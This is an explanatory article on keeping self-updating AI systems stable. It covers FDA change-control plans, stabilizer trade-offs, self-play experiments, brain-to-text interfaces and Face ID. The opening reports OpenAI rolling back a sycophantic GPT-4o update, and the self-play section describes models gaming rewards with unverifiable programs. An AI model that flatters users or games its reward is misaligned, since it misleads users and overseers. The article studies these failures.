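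OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for four or five days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

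### Rules for updating medical AI

In the United States, manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with their application to sell a device. Under a law passed in 2022, once the FDA authorizes the plan, they can make the changes in it without applying again each time. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

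In the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA recommends a similar check, in which the manufacturer compares each modified device with both the original and the last modified version, using acceptance criteria fixed in advance. Test data should be separate from the data used for training and tuning, and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer's plan should also explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not make the change. These are recommendations, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorized plan will probably need a new application.

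Comparing a device with only its original and previous versions can miss a gradual decline. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and then falls by a point with each update. If the permitted loss is one point, ten such updates would pass both comparisons and return the device to 80%. Also comparing each update with the best earlier version would block the second of these updates, because its accuracy would be two points below the best. Retests can also let bad updates through. The manufacturer may repeat a test if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, but a bad update with a 20% chance of passing one test has a 36% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests.

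The guidance also covers devices that update automatically. FDA suggests limiting how far such updates can go and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. It expects manufacturers to keep monitoring safety and performance after updates.

Other parts of the rules are still unsettled. FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025, and finishing it is a priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August 2026, FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. The paper sets no requirements (National Law Review, 2026, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*), and the agency is accepting comments until October 19.

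## Choosing and combining stabilizers

A labelled check can block a bad update, but it doesn't keep the learner stable between tests or supply the right answers, so a developer usually needs more than one stabilizer. The choice depends mainly on whether external ground truth is available, how late it arrives, how fast the world changes, and whether the original model can still do the task.

### Four questions to ask first

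A developer with no labels, no program that checks answers, and no users who correct mistakes can't measure whether updating the model beats leaving it alone, so freezing the weights is the safer default. Even a few hundred labeled test examples make that comparison possible.

Label delay matters because the learner keeps updating on its own signal until the labels arrive. During a week's delay, a learner that updates once a day makes seven such updates, and one that updates every second makes about 600,000. The simplest remedy is to update less often. If the learner has to update quickly, it needs an anchor or resets to limit drift between labels.

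The developer should also compare the label delay with how long conditions last. If conditions last a year and labels take a week, the developer can retrain on correct labels every month and freeze the model in between, without any self-generated signal. If conditions last an hour, week-old labels describe conditions that no longer hold, so the learner has to adapt to each change using a self-generated signal. The labels are then useful mainly for choosing settings and for testing whether the learner does better than a frozen model.

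Whether the original model can still do the job varies even between similar systems. In brain-computer interfaces that turn neural signals into text, for example, the signals from implanted electrodes drift. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual* (Luo, Angrick et al., 2023) reports three months of use without recalibration. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar et al., 2024) reports offline analyses in which another speech interface stayed accurate for at least 20 days with no new training data. But in the 403-day trial of a handwriting interface described in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn et al., 2023), the frozen system got 26.5% of words wrong. Resetting to the original model would be reasonable for weeks in the first two cases, but in the handwriting trial it would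 have brought back that error rate.

### The stabilizers compared

In the table, s is the size of a typical update, r is the fraction of the drift that a pull removes at each update, and b is the strength of a KL penalty.

| Stabilizer | What it interrupts | What it needs | Adaptivity cost | Typical sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward source weights | Build-up of small updates in one direction | A copy of the source weights | No lasting shift beyond about s/r | Accuracy levels off early despite correct labels |
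| Fisher-weighted penalty | Drift in weights that matter to the source model | Inputs that resemble the source data | Slower change in important weights | Rare classes get worse while the average holds |
| Reset | All accumulated error at once | A saved state that works | Relearning, and loss of lasting corrections | Accuracy falls in the same way after every reset |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | Large changes in output probabilities | A saved policy | No shift in log-odds beyond about 1/b | Reward stops rising early, or responses become repetitive |
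| Moving anchor or reference | Sudden jumps, but not slow drift | Outside evidence for each move | Small | Each version resembles the last but not the original |
| Fresh human data | Errors inherited from earlier models | Recent data of known human origin | Small, unless old data dominate | Rare material disappears, or facts go out of date |
| Verifier reward | Reinforcement of popular wrong answers | A task that a program can check | Progress only on what the verifier accepts | One phrase or format spreads as the reward rises |
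| Filter on training examples | Entry of bad examples into training | A test that bad examples tend to fail | Fewer and often easier examples | The supply of examples dries up |
| Purchased labels | Wrong pseudo-labels on chosen cases | Annotators and a good selection rule | Small, apart from the delay | Random audits find confident errors |
| Held-out labelled check | Release of worse versions | Fresh labels kept out of training | Delay to good updates | Scores rise on the old test but not on new cases |

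### Two mixes of 100 questions

The two-answer example shows how the best choice depends on the learner's starting point. Consider two mixes of 100 questions. In the first, the learner's probability of answering correctly before training is 0.6 on 70 questions and 0.4 on the other 30. In the second, it is 0.6 on 40 questions and 0.4 on the other 60. Assume that the more likely answer always wins the vote and that training on one question doesn't affect the others. The table shows expected accuracy after long training.

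| Approach | 70 right majorities (%) | 40 right majorities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 54 | 48 |
| Unrestrained self-training | 70 | 40 |
| Self-training, log-odds limited to a shift of 1 | 62 | 44 |
| True labels on 20 random questions | 76 | 52 |
| True labels on 20 wrong-majority questions | 90 | 60 |

In the first mix, for example, the frozen model scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Unrestrained training makes the model certain of the right answer on 70 questions and of a wrong answer on the other 30. With the limit, the probability of the right answer stops at 0.80 on the 70 and 0.20 on the 30, which halves the gain. The limit also halves the loss in the second mix, but it never turns a loss into a gain, because self-training helps here only if more than half of the majorities are right.

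The developer can find out which mix applies by labelling a random sample of questions. About 40 labels are usually enough to distinguish a mix where the majority answer is right on 70% of questions from one where it is right on 50%, while distinguishing 40% from 50% takes about 150. A frozen model that answered by majority vote over many sampled answers would also score about 70% on the first mix and 40% on the second, so self-training in this example only removes the need to draw those answers each time.

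Wilson and colleagues found that most of the change on a question comes from the other questions in its batch, so errors can spread in a real model. As a rough illustration, suppose each question moves by its own step plus six times the average step of the whole set. In the second mix, 40 questions push towards right answers and 60 towards wrong ones, so the average is −0.2 steps. A question with a right majority then moves by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 steps, and accuracy on the whole set eventually falls to 0% instead of 40%. True labels on 20 of the wrong-majority questions change the average to +0.2. Every question then moves towards its right answer, including the 40 that still have wrong majorities, and accuracy rises to 100%.

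That calculation assumes that the errors all push in the same direction. If they are unrelated and cancel out, the 40 right majorities alone produce an average of +0.4 steps, and the whole set improves without any labels. This would fit the test in which He and colleagues trained on 32 problems with wrong majorities and saw scores rise elsewhere. The share of wrong majorities is therefore a poor guide on its own, and the developer also needs to test the model on questions outside the training set.

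### Combining stabilizers

Adding a second stabilizer can remove some of the benefit of the first. If the developer buys the 20 targeted labels but keeps the limit of 1 on every question, the first mix ends at 71% instead of 90%, again assuming no spread.

The limit is easier to justify when labels arrive late. Suppose a learner starts at 0.4, moves by 0.01 in log-odds per update, and receives no labels for the first 1,000 updates. Without an anchor, it drifts by 10 and then needs about 1,040 labelled updates to get back above 0.5. With an anchor that removes 1% of the drift at each update, it drifts by about 1 and needs about 120 labelled updates. But the anchor also stops it at 0.64, even when every later label is correct. One way to raise this ceiling is to make labelled updates three times as large as unlabelled ones. Wrong drift is still limited to about 1, but labels can move the learner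 by about 3, to 0.93.

A labelled check can mislead if the learner resets more often than the check can detect a problem. Suppose a learner's accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 80% each day, and the learner resets every midnight. Its average accuracy is 85%, and at 100 labels a day the check takes about three days to raise an alarm. Rolling back to the original won't help at that point, because the learner has already declined again after three resets. The developer needs to reset it more often or improve the training signal. Grouping the labelled cases by time since the last reset would reveal the pattern. Accuracy would average 87.5% in the first half of the day and 82.5% in the second, and about two weeks of labels would usually be enough to detect that difference.

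Short intervals between resets limit the damage while the check is still undecided, but they also erase good updates before anyone can confirm them, since detecting a 2-point difference takes about 15 days at this rate. The developer can save a copy of the learner just before a reset and test the copy while the live learner carries on. If the copy passes, later resets can return to it instead of to the original. ASR, the selective-reset method of Lim and colleagues, instead uses a penalty to recover what each reset erased, without labels to show whether it was worth recovering.

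A labelled test can also be used to decide when to move an anchor. In the slow-label example, the learner that stopped at 0.64 could become the new anchor after passing a test. The learner could then reach 0.83, and 0.93 after another move. An imperfect test is still useful. If half of the proposed anchors are bad, and the test blocks 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, about 17% of the accepted anchors will be bad, compared with 50% without a test.

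Research designs for radio receivers combine training on known symbols with training on the receiver's own output. The known symbols, called pilots, show how the channel is distorting the signal. Pilots use capacity that could carry data, and according to *Adaptive and Flexible Model-Based AI for Deep Receivers in Dynamic Channels* (2023), they usually supply too little data to train a neural receiver. The receiver in *Online Meta-Learning For Hybrid Model-Based Deep Receivers* (2022) therefore starts with pilot blocks and then trains on its own decoded data. It uses an error-correcting code to correct each block, and trains on the corrected block only if decoding succeeds. *ViterbiNet* (2019) similarly proposes retraining only when the estimated number of bit errors is below a threshold.

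The 2022 design assumes that the channel changes smoothly enough for a receiver trained on one block to decode the next. After an abrupt change, decoding would probably fail and the receiver would get no new training data. Having no new data is safer than training on wrong data, but the receiver would need new pilots to recover.

### Filters and human examples in self-play

In self-play, a language model both writes and solves its own problems, so errors can enter through the problems as well as the rewards. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards at both points in *Survive or Collapse*, using Qwen3-4B-Base. The model wrote a short Python program and an input, then tried to predict the output. A filter admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

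The solver earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other 15 attempts. The problem writer earned more when the solver failed, judged against either the true output or the output the writer had claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simple language of 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer.

| Filter | Writer judged against | Solver rewarded for | Python accuracy (%) | Simple-language accuracy (%) |
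|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | Truth | 71 | 61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | True output | Truth | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Truth | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |
| Before training | – | – | 14 | 53 |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well in Python as rewarding correct answers. The filter never gave the solver the right answer, but it did use outside information from running each program. Without the filter, even rewarding correct answers failed in Python, because the model wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how the computer displays decimals. This made the recorded output unreliable as an answer. The unfiltered models also collapsed on two other kinds of programming task, which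 is direct evidence that errors spread beyond the training task.

Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested was sufficient without the filter. That holds for Python but is too strong for the simple language, where true rewards kept accuracy close to its starting level even without the filter. The simple-language test had only 150 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the falls to 38% and 18% are clear.

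All the runs also had a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01. By the 1/b formula, a reward of 1 can shift log-odds by 100 at that strength, so the penalty imposed almost no limit, and the experiment doesn't show whether a strong penalty could have replaced the filter. The runs lasted at most 700 steps, and the most stable majority-vote run of He and colleagues collapsed only after about 1,000, so agreement rewards might still fail later even with a filter.

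A partly open filter caused a failure that average scores did not show. In runs with agreement rewards, Pu and colleagues let through a random share of the programs that the filter should have rejected. When they admitted 5% of these programs, accuracy on output prediction stayed at about 67%, but the gap between agreement and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. When they admitted 40%, accuracy on output prediction fell to 0.4%, while the average over a mixture of tasks was still 32.9%, slightly above its starting level.

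In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of the failed programs. By step 500, accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% under a strict filter. This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of admitting 5% from the start, so either the timing matters or results vary a lot between runs.

Adding ground truth in only one place can also make training less stable. In Python without the filter, the agreement-trained solver collapsed sooner when the problem writer was judged against true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that the writer then produced clean, simple programs on which the solver's answers could quickly agree, whether or not they were right. But this may not be a general rule, because in the simple language, judging the writer against true outputs raised the model's final accuracy from 18% to 38%.

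The strict filter's drawback is a shortage of new material. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposed problems entered the pool, and progress stopped. Pu and colleagues think the shortage arose mainly because problems at the right level were hard to find, and they suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, R-Few. It uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The problem writer receives up to five of these examples before writing each question. The solver trains only on questions of medium difficulty, both human and model-written. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. R-Zero is an earlier self-play method that uses no human examples.

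| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

These gains don't all come from the human examples, because R-Few also changed how the models trained. Removing the difficulty filter from the larger model lowered its mathematics average from 71.0% to 69.1%, a drop of 1.9 points and more than half of its 3.4-point lead over R-Zero. None of the ablations removed only the human data. The comparison between 1% and 5% human data better isolates its effect, with a gain of 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

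The evidence that R-Few kept the questions varied is better. R-Zero's questions became more alike during the first 50 steps and then grew much longer, while R-Few's stayed stable in both respects. The solver trained for only 100 steps, though, so this is weak evidence about a learner that runs for months. Human examples from one subject mostly helped the solver in that subject, which suggests a developer should collect them where the learner is drifting or the world has changed.

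### Brain-to-text interfaces

Fan and colleagues' handwriting trial tested a self-updating learner for much longer. A man with a spinal cord injury imagined writing sentences shown on a screen, and a neural network turned his brain signals into letter probabilities. Language models then chose the most likely sentence. The system used this corrected sentence as the pseudo-label for the signals that had produced it and updated the network after every sentence, which took about 9 seconds. To limit overfitting and forgetting, it mixed new sentences with older ones and stopped each update once the training loss was low enough.

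In 15 sessions over 403 days, the updating system got 6.2% of words wrong, compared with 26.5% for the frozen one. In a later analysis of recorded signals, with better settings, the error was 3.7% when the system trained on its own corrected sentences and 2.1% when it trained on the true ones. Self-generated labels therefore gave most of the benefit of true labels.

The language models were by far the most important part. The network's letter error, before any language correction, was 4.8% with the full method, 6.4% without the older sentences and 19.2% when the network trained on its own uncorrected output. The language models can correct the network because they were trained on human text and don't share its errors. But they score only how likely a sentence is, so they can turn a misread sentence into a fluent wrong one. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by changing letters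 at random, and the updated network's error rose more slowly than the labels' error. Fluent mistakes could do more harm than random ones because they are less likely to cancel out.

A speech interface now in home use adds the user's judgement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which causes paralysis, who used the interface for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. After each sentence, he could correct the text and rate its accuracy. He rated 53.3% of 183,060 sentences as correct, corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. A language model alone might accept one of the mostly correct sentences, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", because it is fluent.

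The system fine-tunes its network in the background on sentences that the user has confirmed. The network can still learn from these sentences, because the language models have often corrected its output before the user sees it. The system trains on about two-thirds of the new sentences and holds out the rest. Each training batch also includes data from three earlier days, and the system keeps an updated network only if it does better on the held-out sentences. The user can add up to 20 prompted sentences at the start of a day, which serve the same purpose as a radio's pilot signals.

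This design combines old data, a held-out check and fresh ground truth that arrives within seconds. The held-out sentences probably also come from those the user confirmed, so the check would miss many of the cases where the system fails. Reuse also weakens the check, because the system can test up to 50 updates a session on the same small set, although new sentences replace it the next day. In prompted tests, the interface reached more than 99% word accuracy, but Card and colleagues also replaced the network with a better one and regularly retrained it on all past data. They didn't test the system without the held-out check, so its contribution is unknown. Like Fan and colleagues' trial, this one had a single participant.

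### Face ID

Face ID, Apple's system for unlocking a phone by face, also updates itself in use. It is only a partial example of a self-updating learner, because it changes the stored descriptions of the user's face but not the neural network that compares faces. In one of the two kinds of update that Apple's *Facial matching security* describes, Face ID may keep a new description after a successful match, use it for a limited number of further matches, and then discard it. This update relies on the system's own decision that the face matched, and the expiry limits how long a mistake can last.

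The other update relies on the passcode as outside evidence of the user's identity. If Face ID fails to recognize a face but the match is close enough, and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID captures the face again and adds the new description to its stored data. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives the example of shaving off a full beard. Face ID also discards this description later, after a limited number of matches or if the user stops matching it.

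A correct passcode shows that the person holding the phone knows it, but not whose face the camera saw. Requiring a near match as well prevents Face ID from learning the face of every friend who borrows the phone. If the threshold for a near match is too strict, the system can't follow a large change in the user's appearance, but if it is too loose, a sibling who looks similar and knows the passcode could gradually become an accepted user. Expiry doesn't fully protect against this, because the sibling could enter the passcode again after each failed match.
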